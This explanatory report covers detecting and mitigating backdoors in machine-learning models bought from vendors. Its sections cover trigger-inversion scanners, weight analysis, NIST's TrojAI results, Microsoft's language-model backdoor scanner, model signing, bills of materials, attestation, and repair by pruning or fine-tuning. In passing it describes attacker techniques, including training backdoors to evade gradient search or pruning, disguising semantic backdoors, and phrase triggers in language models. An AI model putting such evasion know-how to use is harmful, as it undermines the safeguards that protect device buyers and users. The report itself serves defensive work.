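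Object detectors take even longer to scan, because they produce many boxes per picture and a trigger might affect any of them. In one TrojAI round, teams had ten minutes to scan each object detector. According to Reese and colleagues, several existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, needed 50 hours on average.

Much of the later work has aimed to make the search faster. K-Arm, from a TrojAI team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, works on one class at a time but switches often between them. It favors classes whose masks are small or shrinking quickly, with some randomness so that it doesn't miss a class whose mask shrinks slowly at first. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier scanners, one of them Neural Cleanse. The same team's ODSCAN checks an object detector in a few hundred seconds. It picks out the most likely pairs of classes, drops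 unpromising boxes during the search, and considers only patches shaped like polygons. On 594 models its average accuracy was 0.94, against 0.61 for scanners adapted from image classification. But TrojAI's patches were polygons, so the restriction suited the test. It would also suit a printed sticker, but not a trigger such as rain.

An attacker can try to make gradient search fail. The search works because a backdoored model usually responds to patterns that only roughly resemble the trigger, and it can follow these near misses to the real one. A TrojAI team at Indiana University showed that an attacker can train the model to respond to a much narrower range of patterns, which removes most of the near misses. Their technique, GRASP, evaded gradient-based detection without making the backdoor less effective.

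### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis treats the weights as a large collection of numbers and looks for statistical anomalies, without running the model on any input.

The simplest version uses only the last layer of the network, where each class has its own row of weights. If a backdoor sends every input with the trigger to "van", that class has to accept a much wider range of features than the others. A TrojAI team at the University of California San Diego found that such a class's row of weights tends to have an unusually large sum. Summing each row and applying a standard test for a single outlier requires no pictures and almost no computing. However, how much the rows naturally vary depends on the network's design and training data, so the inspector would ideally set the threshold by examining many other models.

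Most weight analysis needs a set of reference models, some clean and some with backdoors, and the inspector must know which are which. A program calculates figures for each layer of these models, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. It uses these figures to train a simple classifier to tell the clean models from the backdoored ones. It then calculates the same figures for the delivered model, and the classifier uses them to estimate the probability that the model has a backdoor.

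Researchers usually report the performance of such detectors as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The reference models have to resemble the delivered model closely. Two clean networks of the same design can still have very different weights, because training starts from random numbers and the neurons in a layer can be reordered without changing what the network computes. To address this, one TrojAI team sorted the weights in each layer by size. For traffic-sign classifiers that had started from random weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. For models that had all started from the same pretrained network, sorting lowered the AUC, from 1.0 to 0.80 for one design. The neurons in those models were probably already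 in matching order, which sorting disrupted.

A shared starting point makes detection easier in another way, because the inspector can subtract the base model's weights and study only what changed. A device maker can do this if the vendor started from a public base model. But if that base model already had a backdoor, the subtraction would remove most of the evidence.

The number of reference models varies a lot. One team got an AUC above 0.95 with 20, but these were tiny networks that classified small pictures of clothing. TrojAI's first image round supplied 1,000. A device maker making its own reference models would need training data like the vendor's and enough computing power to train the same design dozens of times.

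Weight analysis also tends to work less well on larger models. Reese and colleagues suggest that a backdoor is harder to detect in these models because many tiny weight changes can add up to a strong effect. They add that an attacker who knows about the method can adjust the weights to look normal.

### How TrojAI tested the detectors

Researchers who invent a detector usually also build the backdoored models they test it on, which makes it easy to tune one to the other. In TrojAI, the US standards agency NIST and its partners built the models, while outside teams built the detectors.

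The program ran in rounds, usually with one kind of model each. NIST trained models with and without backdoors and typically split them into three groups. It published one group with the answers, so teams could develop detectors, and kept the other two secret. Teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran on its own machines with no internet connection. They could submit about every 12 hours and saw their scores on one of the secret groups. NIST used the other secret group to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to those scores.

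NIST built 19,264 models across all rounds of the program, about half of them with backdoors. The smallest had a few layers, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion weights. The first round, in June 2020, used classifiers for synthetic road signs. Later image models could have up to four triggers, or a trigger that changed the color of the whole picture. Some triggers worked only on one class, in one position or in one color. The program then moved on to text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and language models. NIST also published fewer example models over time, and in some rounds it published only one clean model and one poisoned one.

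The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each approach in their chapters on weight analysis and trigger inversion. A dash means those chapters give no result. The figures come from different teams, so small differences mean little.

| Kind of model | Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road-sign classifiers | June 2020 | – | 0.91 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
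| Road-sign classifiers | September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors | February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Question-answering models | August 2023 | 0.97 | – |
| Android malware detectors | November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network-attack detectors | February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

These are good results for detection methods developed without access to the triggers. The two rounds that tested object detectors are the most informative for a camera maker. The August 2022 round used two model designs and one dataset, and weight analysis did as well as trigger inversion. The February 2023 round mixed several designs and datasets, and the best weight analysis fell to 0.75 while trigger inversion stayed at 0.93. Weight analysis evidently depends on having reference models similar to the one being inspected, which a device maker is least likely to have.

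Results also depend on the detector. In the February 2021 round of image classifiers, three teams used trigger inversion and got AUCs of 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61.

Detectors will probably do worse outside the competition. TrojAI's evaluators took detectors from three consecutive rounds and ran each on the models from the other two. Many detectors that did well in their own round did much worse in the others, although one team's became more general over time. All three rounds used image classifiers, so they differed much less from one another than commercial products do. Later analysis found that many detectors were also very sensitive to details of how a model was trained, such as the number of passes through the data. A device maker often doesn't know these details.

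False alarms were a problem throughout the program. Detectors often flagged clean models that made many mistakes on some class or had learned an accidental shortcut from unpoisoned data. False alarms matter more to a buyer than to a competition entrant. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a competition where half the models have backdoors, nine alarms in ten are correct. Nobody knows how many commercial models have backdoors, but if one in 1,000 did, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. A clean result would lower the odds of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,000, provided real backdoors are as easy to detect as the ones in the tests.

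TrojAI normally admitted a backdoored model only if the backdoor worked reliably, but an attacker may accept a less reliable one. For example, a truck owner who avoids the higher toll on half of all trips still saves money. When researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute tried detectors on question-answering models with weaker backdoors, the AUC typically fell by less than 0.05. With the language models, however, four detectors had perfect scores in the official round, but the worst of them did little better than guessing on models with less reliable backdoors.

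The perfect scores for language models are less impressive than they look, because the official test used only 12 models and the triggers were fixed phrases that the models had practically memorized. One model, for example, always continued the word "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer", which completed its own trigger. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge, partly because the number of possible text inputs is enormous.

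### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Devices that respond to spoken or written requests may contain a language model. Gradient search is awkward for these models because it relies on small changes to the input, and a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's color can. In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that doesn't use gradients. It tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. At 8 bits per weight, the smallest would take up about 270 megabytes, which a phone or a car could easily hold.

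The scanner relies on three signals. One is a change in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the text most influence the next word. When a trigger is present, a backdoored model's attention falls largely on the trigger and very little on the rest of the request. Another signal is that the output becomes much more predictable. A request for a poem about joy has many possible answers, but when the trigger is placed before it, the model always produces the attacker's sentence.

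Training data that a language model has memorized can also reveal a backdoor. Microsoft found that backdoored models memorize the poisoned examples especially well. When researchers prompted such a model with only the special markers that normally structure a chat, it tended to output fragments of those examples, including the trigger.

The third signal is that triggers are fuzzy, so the inspector doesn't have to find the exact one. If the attacker trained the model to respond to the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, the first few letters may be enough to activate the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger could also activate backdoors in language models.

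The scanner first gets the model to output memorized text and picks out suspicious fragments. It then scores each fragment by how strongly it produces these signals, and returns a ranked list of likely triggers. The scan runs the model many times but requires no training, and the inspector doesn't need to know what the backdoor does.

Microsoft's announcement describes the false-positive rate as low but gives no figures. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed output (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a small sample, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13.

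The scanner did less well on backdoors that make a model write insecure code, where the output is different each time. It found a working trigger in most of the six models tested. Microsoft warns that the scanner can miss some other kinds of backdoor, that it needs the model's weights, and that nobody has yet tried it on models that handle images as well as text. The company recommends using it alongside other defenses.

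The scanner may have particular trouble with triggers that are a subject instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorization signal on a model whose backdoor responds to people who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. Of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It asked about the title of the fourth book and would not have activated the backdoor. The experiment covered only the memorization step, but the scanner can rank only the triggers that this step extracts.

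### Placing a secret order

A buyer can also test the supplier. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) imagine a consumer protection authority that poses as a customer. It sends a dataset and full training instructions to a company that trains models for others, and the company returns a model. This resembles the arrangement in *BadNets*, except that the customer knows exactly how the model should have been trained and can repeat that training.

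In this study, the attacker adds to the training data a whole category of pictures unrelated to the model's task and gives them one of the existing labels, so the backdoor has no patch for an inspector to find. In one example, a classifier for animals and vehicles learns to label fruit and vegetables as horses.

The authority first trains 14 clean models and 14 poisoned ones of its own, starting each from different random weights. It then runs the supplier's model and its own models on the same pictures and measures how much their scores for the classes differ. If $d(\theta,\theta_i)$ is the distance between the supplier's model $\theta$ and the authority's clean model $\theta_i$, the suspicion score is

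$$s(\theta)=\text{median}_i\; d(\theta,\theta_i)$$

The authority calls the model poisoned if this score is above a threshold. It chooses the threshold that best separates its own clean models from its own poisoned ones, as measured by

$$J=\text{share of poisoned models caught}+\text{share of clean models passed}-1$$

Guessing gives a $J$ of about 0, and perfect detection gives 1.

Berta and colleagues tried this on two collections of everyday pictures with ten classes each. With ordinary training, $J$ was 0.86 on both, meaning the method judged 26 of 28 models correctly. It rose to 1.00 when the authority asked for adversarial training, which uses pictures with small, deliberately misleading changes. With ordinary training, K-Arm, which looks for small patches, had a $J$ of 0.36 on one collection and 0 on the other. With adversarial training, it had a $J$ of 0 on both. Even a perfect score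 on 28 models is not conclusive, because the 95% confidence interval extends down to 0.80.

The method was less reliable on faces, where the best $J$ was 0.71. Its reliability also depended heavily on which pictures the authority used for the comparison, and the best choice differed between tasks.

A supplier that knows about the test can train its poisoned model to imitate a clean one on ordinary pictures. To counter this, the authority uses the supplier's model to generate artificial pictures that the model confidently assigns to a class, although they look unlike that class's training examples. With the fruit backdoor, the artificial pictures for "horse" looked rather like fruit. On a mixture of models that included such disguised backdoors, comparing the models on artificial pictures gave a $J$ of 0.68 with 28 reference models and 0.72 with 180. Comparing them on ordinary test pictures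 gave 0.39 and 0.48.

The authority needs the complete training data and instructions, so the method can't check a model that a vendor trained on private pictures. A high score doesn't prove bad intent, because a supplier that cut training short to save money could get one too. A supplier that suspects a test can train that one model honestly. The result is evidence about how the supplier treats customers in general. The method would not detect poisoning by a labeling contractor in the vendor's own pictures, because the authority provides its own pictures for the test.

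### What a small device maker could run

None of these tests has to run on the device. They are limited by the company's own computers, data and expertise, and by what the vendor is willing to hand over.

| Test | What the vendor must provide | Clean data and reference models | Computing | Feasible before shipping? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger inversion | Weights in a form that allows gradients | Some ordinary pictures of each class | Minutes to days on one graphics processor | Yes, for small image models |
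| Last-layer check | Weights | None, though reference models help set the threshold | Very little | Yes, but only for broad backdoors |
| Full weight analysis | Weights and details of the design | Clean and backdoored models of a similar kind | Little for the scan, a lot to train the reference models | Only if somebody else supplies the reference models |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights of a language model | Ordinary text requests | Many runs of the model, no training | Yes, for small language models |
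| Mystery shopping | Training to order, on the customer's data | The full training set and about 28 reference models | About 100 times the cost of training one model | Rarely |

Trigger inversion is the most practical option for the traffic-camera company. The company can photograph vehicles itself, and the search is short because there are only six classes. In TrojAI, each detector could use one graphics processor with 32 gigabytes of memory, comparable to a powerful workstation. The harder requirement is an engineer who can adapt research code to the vendor's model and set a sensible threshold. A scan that worked on NIST's road signs may need considerable adjustment before its result on vans and trucks is meaningful.

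Mystery shopping makes more sense for a regulator or an industry association. The reference models are expensive, but Berta and colleagues point out that an authority can reuse them as long as the test remains secret. Reference models for weight analysis could also be reused if a group of device makers paid for them together, since many products start from the same few base models.

Before signing the contract, the company should also find out which file it will get. A vendor may supply only a version prepared for the device, which might not allow gradient calculations, so the company would have to ask for the full-precision model as well. Testing the full-precision model does not establish whether quantization changes the result.

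If a scan raises an alarm, the company needs a way to check it. Weight analysis gives only a probability that the model is poisoned, and the vendor can reasonably reply that clean models sometimes look odd too. Trigger inversion produces a pattern that an engineer can test by printing it, attaching it to the back of a truck and driving the truck past the camera.

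## Second view: verify where the model came from

Scanning a model for backdoors requires assumptions about the trigger, and an attacker needs only one trigger that no scanner covers. Supporters of the second view would have the device maker check provenance, which is evidence of who built the model, what they built it from, where the data came from, and whether anyone has changed the model or data along the way.

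Those questions have a limited number of answers. An attacker could invent many triggers, but the traffic camera's classifier came from one training run, which used one base model, a few collections of pictures and perhaps a few labeling contractors. Checking the file's signature takes the same small effort whatever the trigger is. The result is also definite, because the file either matches the one the vendor signed or doesn't. The scanners in TrojAI, by contrast, often flagged clean models.

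Device makers already rely on provenance for most of their software. A camera's operating system may contain millions of lines of code that the camera company has never read, and testing could not rule out a hidden function in it. The company gets the code from a supplier it trusts and checks that nobody altered it in transit. Google (2025) argues for treating models the same way. Signing a model during training and checking the signature before every use would prevent most of the attacks shown on Google's diagram of where an attacker could compromise a model.

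### Signing the files

A signature starts with a cryptographic hash, a short number that a program calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 method gives a 256-bit number for a file of any size. Changing a single weight changes the hash completely, and nobody has publicly shown a way to construct a different file with the same hash. The vendor then signs the hash with a private key that only it holds:

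$$h=H(\text{file}),\qquad \sigma=\text{Sign}(k_{\text{private}},\,h)$$

The buyer recalculates $h$ from the file it received and uses the vendor's public key to check the signature $\sigma$ against it. The check fails if anyone has altered the file. It also fails if somebody else signed it, provided the buyer has the vendor's real public key.

A model usually comes as several files, including the weights and settings. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a common format for signing them together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, which lists every file with its hash and puts one signature on the whole list. Vendors can sign with an ordinary company certificate or with Sigstore, a service that issues a short-lived certificate to someone who has logged in and records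 the signing in a public log.

A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through the templates and other small files around a model, which developers often leave unsigned because they expect to edit them. Signing the entire release and checking it when the model runs would stop this attack, but public model collections rarely do so. In the traffic camera, one such file might be a short text list of the class names in order. If an attacker swapped "truck" and "van" in that file, the camera would mislabel both without any change to the weights.

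Some large vendors now sign their models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. In the example given there, a developer verifies DashCamNet, a model for dashboard cameras, by downloading the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then running one command. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* gives similar instructions for the Granite models. It also lists the identities or certificate fingerprints that should appear, since anyone can produce a valid signature under their own name. IBM still calls signing "an experimental feature". Google has worked with Kaggle, a site where people share models, on a prototype that signs models automatically as they are uploaded.

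Checking signatures has lagged behind signing models. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), which concerns models on servers, notes that enforcing signatures at download is still manual. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* says that the company's deployment software compares checksums automatically but leaves the signature for the user to verify. An unchecked signature gives no more protection than the mismatched checksum that Gu and colleagues found in the Caffe Model Zoo. Mandates may help, since *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that they increase the number of signatures.

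NVIDIA signs a model just before publishing it, after training, optimization and packaging. The signature can therefore reveal later changes to the file, but not earlier tampering with the training pictures. Maruseac and colleagues list training-data sources among the details that OpenSSF hopes to add to the format later.

### Recording the build

To trace the file further back, the device maker needs a signed record of how the vendor made it. Software companies already have formats for such records. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes one, SLSA, which lists the system that built a program, its instructions and settings, the computing environment, and the hash of each component. For the vehicle classifier, the equivalent record would include the training program, its settings, and hashes of the base model and the folder of pictures. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts*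 (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, describes steps towards tamper-proof records of this kind.

One record is seldom enough, because the vendor or the device maker usually changes the model after training. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that each round of fine-tuning, pruning or quantization produces a new file, which somebody has to hash and sign. If the vendor signs only the full-precision model, that signature can't be used to verify the smaller file that runs in the camera.

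Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured this gap for language models that people run on their own computers. They took the 200 most-downloaded collections of quantized models in the GGUF format, 198 of which had usable files, and checked whether each recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the quantization and get an identical file. None of the 198 did. The original weights and other inputs were obtainable for up to 148, but no collection recorded the full computing environment used for the conversion.

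The environment matters because processors round numbers differently. Some calculate $a\times b+c$ in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. The results occasionally differ in the last digit, which can make the quantization program choose a different scale for a whole block of weights. Two conversions of the same model can therefore produce different files without any tampering, so a mismatch does not show that anyone tampered.

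Liu and Tsai also showed how to close most of the gap. They tried to reproduce eight published files from four collections, and succeeded with only one using just the information on the model's page. With the missing rounding setting and the exact number format of each part of the model, they reproduced seven on an ordinary PC processor. Standardizing the rounding setting did not measurably affect the quality of the model they tested.

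A device maker that hires a separate company to convert its models has a particular reason to ask for these details, because a dishonest converter can plant a backdoor and sign the result with its own valid key. Repeating the conversion would expose that change, but it would reproduce any backdoor already in the full-precision model.

### Listing the ingredients

A bill of materials is a list of everything that went into a product, in a form that programs can read. Two software formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now cover AI. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) sets out CycloneDX as an industry standard. CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* gives the example of a text-to-speech model whose entry names a specific version of another model as its ancestor and links to a separate entry for its training data. Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) describe how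 SPDX's developers added 36 fields for models, datasets and their origins. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) presents a release candidate with updated sections on models and datasets.

Governments have also begun to specify what such lists should contain. TechInformed's *CISA G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements* reports that the G7's version has seven groups of entries, including one for dataset properties.

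A bill of materials would have helped with the base-model problem in the traffic camera. If a researcher discovers a backdoor in a widely used base model, a company with a bill of materials can search for that model's name and version in every product it sells. Without one, it has to ask each vendor, and the vendor may not remember.

In practice, the lists have large gaps. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, ran an automatic generator on 97,940 models from the largest public collection. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. Only 39% of the lists named a dataset, and none contained information about training. Nearly every list had a description of the model, but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholder text.

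These results partly reflect the tool. It found no statement of intended use for any model, even though that is a standard part of a model card, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction rules may have affected which fields appeared. Most of the models generate text, but 84% of the 1,082 image classifiers had a named dataset, which is more encouraging for a camera maker. Still, a buyer who sees a name such as "street pictures, version 3" knows which collection the vendor used but not whether a contractor mislabeled some of it.

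### Keeping the approved file on the device

Once the company has accepted a model, it has to make sure its cameras run that file and no other. Secure boot is the usual foundation. The chip contains a small startup program and a public key that nobody can overwrite. At power-on, the startup program checks the signature on the next piece of software before running it, and that piece checks the one after it. The model is often a separate data file, so the company has to extend these checks to it.

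A small device generally has enough computing power for this. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of machine learning on microcontrollers, the tiny processors in cheap sensors. The survey found that secure boot was practical, but that encrypted connections and some protections against hardware attacks needed too much computing power.

Updates need a similar check. The camera should install a new model only if the company signed it, but a valid signature is not sufficient. Suppose version 7 of the classifier turned out to have a backdoor and the company replaced it with version 8. The signature on version 7 remains valid, so an attacker who could send files to the camera could reinstall it. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter $c$ in protected memory that can only go up. The camera accepts an update with version number $v$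 only if

$$\text{the signature is valid}\quad\text{and}\quad v\ge c$$

and sets $c$ to $v$ after installing it. The version number has to be part of what the company signs, or the attacker could simply edit it. If version 8 has a fault of its own, the company can't send version 7 back out either. It has to reissue the older model under a new number.

### Attestation and Microsoft's two questions

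The company may also want evidence from a camera on a distant pole that these checks worked. Attestation provides this. A protected part of the chip calculates hashes of the software and the model, then signs them with a key unique to that device, along with a random number $r$ that the company has just sent:

$$E=\text{Sign}(k_{\text{device}},\; r\,\|\,H(\text{software})\,\|\,H(\text{model}))$$

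The symbol $\|$ means joining the values. The company compares the hashes with its list of approved ones. Because $r$ is new each time, malware can't replay an answer from before it infected the camera. The attestation architecture published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, separates three roles: the attester produces the evidence, the verifier evaluates it, and the relying party acts on the result. Here these might be the camera, the company's server and the toll operator. Sharif has proposed extending signed records from the training data to each output, but this is an individual draft, not an IETF standard.

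Attestation covers the machine and its contents, but it does not show that the contents are safe. In its September 2026 guidance, *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, Microsoft recommends asking two questions before releasing a model, a key or private data to a device. The first is whether to trust the runtime, meaning the hardware and software on which the model will run. The second is whether to trust the artifacts, such as the weights, based on trust in the system that built and delivered them. Attestation addresses the first question and provenance the second. Both are needed because a "clean runtime can still execute a poisoned artifact" and a good model can run on a compromised machine.

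Microsoft adds that approval should expire. A device that passed last month may have changed since, so it should have to present fresh evidence to keep its access. Devices that are offline for long periods have to run the checks themselves, because nobody can send them a warning or withdraw a key.

The guidance also applies attestation to the vendor. It treats the system that built the model as another runtime that needs its own evidence, and follows the chain back to hardware the buyer accepts. This would catch a vendor that secretly used a different training program from the one it declared, but not a mislabeled photograph of a truck, because a person chose the label and the training hardware can only confirm which label it received.

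### Proving a single result on a cheap chip

Attestation shows what a device has loaded. Malware that infects the device later could still bypass the model and report arbitrary answers. To rule that out, the device can produce a signed proof that a particular answer came from a particular model.

The difficulty on a small device is memory. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) used a development board with a 110-megahertz processor and memory divided into an ordinary area of 192 kilobytes and a secure area of 64 kilobytes. The image classifier took up 76.4 kilobytes, too much for the secure area. Putting it there would also have added tens of thousands of lines of code to the most sensitive part of the chip, where a single bug could expose the device's keys.

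VECODI leaves the model in ordinary memory and guards it with a small amount of secure code. This code first checks that the program and model match their approved hashes and locks the memory that holds them. When a request arrives, it turns off interrupts and lets the program take a picture from the sensor and classify it. No other software can run during this time, so malware cannot swap the picture or change the answer. The secure code then locks the memory again and signs the result.

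The secure part needs 1,523 lines of code, against 34,865 for a version that runs the whole model there. Kiri and colleagues measured these times, averaged over 100 runs:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Classifying an image without protection | 1,160.93 ms |
| Extra time for protection | 0.83 ms |
| Signing the proof | 230.38 ms |
| Setting up the protected program | 76.57 ms |
| Authorizing a user | 457.03 ms |

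The paper's headline overhead of 0.07% covers only the extra 0.83 milliseconds. It excludes the signature, on the grounds that any secure alternative would also have to sign its results. If a company's cameras currently sign nothing, each classification would take about 20% longer. Setup and authorization matter less because the device can do them once and then classify many images.

A chip that needs more than a second per image is too slow for most traffic, but it might suit a parking sensor. Because interrupts are off, the device can't respond to anything else while it processes an image. Kiri and colleagues also exclude attacks by someone who opens the device or interferes with its power supply, which a company with roadside cameras may have to consider.

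They also assume that the model provider is honest, reasoning that a provider who can already choose the model gains nothing from forging its answers. The assumption is sensible for a system designed to catch malware on the device, but it means the proof is equally valid for a poisoned model.

### A swapped file and a poisoned one

Two versions of the toll fraud show where the chain works. In one, an attacker breaks into the server that hosts the camera company's model download and replaces the file with a backdoored copy. In the other, a labeling contractor plants the yellow-sticker backdoor in the training pictures, and the vendor unknowingly trains the model on them and signs it.

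| Check | Swapped file | Poisoned but honestly signed file |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's signature | Fails, because the hash has changed | Passes |
| Build record | Contains no file with this hash | Matches, and includes the hash of the folder with the stickers |
| Bill of materials | Describes a different file | Accurate, and names the contractor's pictures |
| Update check on the camera | Fails without the company's signature | Passes |
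| Attestation | Hash is not on the approved list | Hash is on the approved list |
| Proof of a result | Fails for the approved model | Shows that the approved model answered "van" |

The swapped file should fail at the first check. If the attacker signs it with a different key, the signature is valid but the name on it is wrong, which is why IBM's instructions include the expected identity. The later checks help if the attacker acts at a later stage, for example by tampering with a camera in the field, but they can't make up for skipping the first one. If a company doesn't check the vendor's signature and adds the swapped file to its own approved list, every camera will report the swapped file as the correct model.

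The poisoned file passes every check because its records are all true. The vendor did build it from those pictures, and nobody has altered it since. The chain also keeps the backdoor intact, since it ensures that the model reaches the camera exactly as the vendor trained it.

### What the records are good for afterwards

Defenders of provenance can accept all of this and still want the records, because they are useful once somebody notices a problem. In OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), Mihai Maruseac of Google looks forward to being able to "inspect the ML supply chain immediately in case of incidents". Microsoft also expects provenance to help investigators determine which model acted on which data, and under what policy.

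Suppose the toll operator finds that trucks with yellow stickers have been paying the lower rate. The company has 50,000 cameras running three versions of the classifier (the figures are invented). Bills of materials show that two versions used the contractor's pictures, and attestation records show that 31,000 cameras loaded one of those two versions. The company can replace the model in those cameras and leave the other 19,000 alone, whereas without the records it would have to suspect all 50,000.

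The records also help investigators narrow the list of suspects. If the vendor kept the training pictures, investigators can use the hash to confirm that the folder is the one the vendor used and that nobody has since removed the stickers. Separate hashes for each contractor's batch would help them trace the stickered pictures to one contractor. This works only if the vendor has an obligation or a reason to store the pictures, because a hash can't restore deleted ones.

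Defenders also expect records to deter vendors. A vendor that signs a backdoored model can't later blame the customer for altering it. If the signature is in a public log, the vendor would also find it harder to secretly give one customer a different version, because the log would show the extra signature. This is plausible for an established company with a reputation to lose, but neither OpenSSF nor Microsoft offers evidence that records have deterred anyone. Records would do little to deter an anonymous contributor who uploads poisoned pictures to the web, since that person signs nothing.

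Recall and investigation can begin only after someone finds the backdoor. If trucks with stickers paid too little on every trip, someone would probably notice it in the toll accounts eventually. A backdoor that works only in the rain, for a handful of trucks, might go unnoticed for as long as the camera is in use.

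## Third view: limit the damage a bad model can do

A device maker can scan a model and check every signature but still install a model with a backdoor. Supporters of the third view think device makers should expect this and design the product so that a poisoned model does little harm.

The case for this view starts from the limits of the other two. After several years of running TrojAI, Reese and colleagues concluded that no single safeguard is enough. They recommend combining careful data sourcing and provenance checks with run-time filtering and continuous monitoring.

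Even without poisoning, a vehicle classifier with 88% accuracy gets about one vehicle in eight wrong, so a toll operator needs some way to catch mistakes. A safeguard that responds to the wrong answer can work whether the cause was a sticker or a dirty lens, and nobody has to guess the trigger. However, an attacker can target the cases where the safeguard is weakest, so a safeguard that catches most accidental errors won't necessarily catch most attacks.

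### Repairing the model before it ships

The company can try to remove a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. One method is pruning, which deletes neurons that are inactive on clean data. *BadNets* showed that some neurons become active only when the trigger is present, so deleting them should disable the backdoor.

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) ran clean inputs through backdoored networks and recorded each neuron's average activity. They then deleted neurons from one late layer, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs had dropped by about 4%. The attack success rate fell from 99% to 0% for a face recognizer, from 77% to 13% for a spoken-digit recognizer, and from 98% to 35% for a road-sign detector.

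The backdoors stopped working only after 68% to 82% of the neurons in that layer were removed. A defender can't tell when enough neurons are gone, because measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger. Liu and colleagues also showed that an attacker can evade pruning by making the same neurons handle both clean inputs and the trigger. They therefore combined pruning with a short period of retraining on clean data, which in the best case cut attack success to 0% and reduced accuracy by only 0.4%. Later attacks overcame pruning in other ways. Against the attack in *Marksman Backdoor* (2022), pruning reduced clean accuracy faster than it reduced attack success.

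Fine-tuning on trusted data is simpler, since the company continues training the model on pictures it collected and labeled itself. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) tried this on three network designs with four kinds of trigger. A few passes through the clean data sharply reduced attack success without hurting accuracy, but one design still gave the attacker's answer almost 20% of the time when the trigger was a black square.

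Truong and colleagues describe their clean dataset as small, but it was a quarter of the size of the poisoned one. NVIDIA's vehicle classifier was trained on 60,000 images, so the same proportion would be 15,000 trustworthy labeled images. A company that can collect that many might consider training its own classifier.

In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" model. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) is a version of distillation that trains a backdoored student to focus on the same parts of each picture as the teacher, in order to repair it. Reese and colleagues cite work that neutralized backdoors this way using only 5% of the clean training data. The result depends on having a good teacher, but a device maker that already had a clean model for the same task could install that model instead.

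A vendor can make a more thorough repair because it has the training data. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) describes a method that relies on models usually learning poisoned examples more easily than clean ones. The method deliberately trains a strongly backdoored model, uses it to pick out the poisoned examples, and trains a new model on the rest. This brought attack success below 2% for six kinds of attack. A device maker that holds only the weights can't use this method, but could ask the vendor to.

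### TrojAI's attempts at repair

TrojAI added repair to its competition in its second phase. It scored each method by fidelity, which combines how much of the attack the method removes with how much accuracy the model keeps:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

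If a repair cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 95% to 19% and lowers accuracy from 88% to 83.6%, fidelity is 0.80 × 0.95, or 0.76. For a model that never had a backdoor, the first factor is 1, so fidelity depends only on the lost accuracy.

These are results for road-sign classifiers from the June 2024 round:

| Method | Attack success, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
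|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting the model's internal signals | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Pruning did the most harm to clean models. A device maker usually doesn't know whether its model has a backdoor. If most vendors' models are clean, pruning every model as a precaution would mainly make cameras perform worse.

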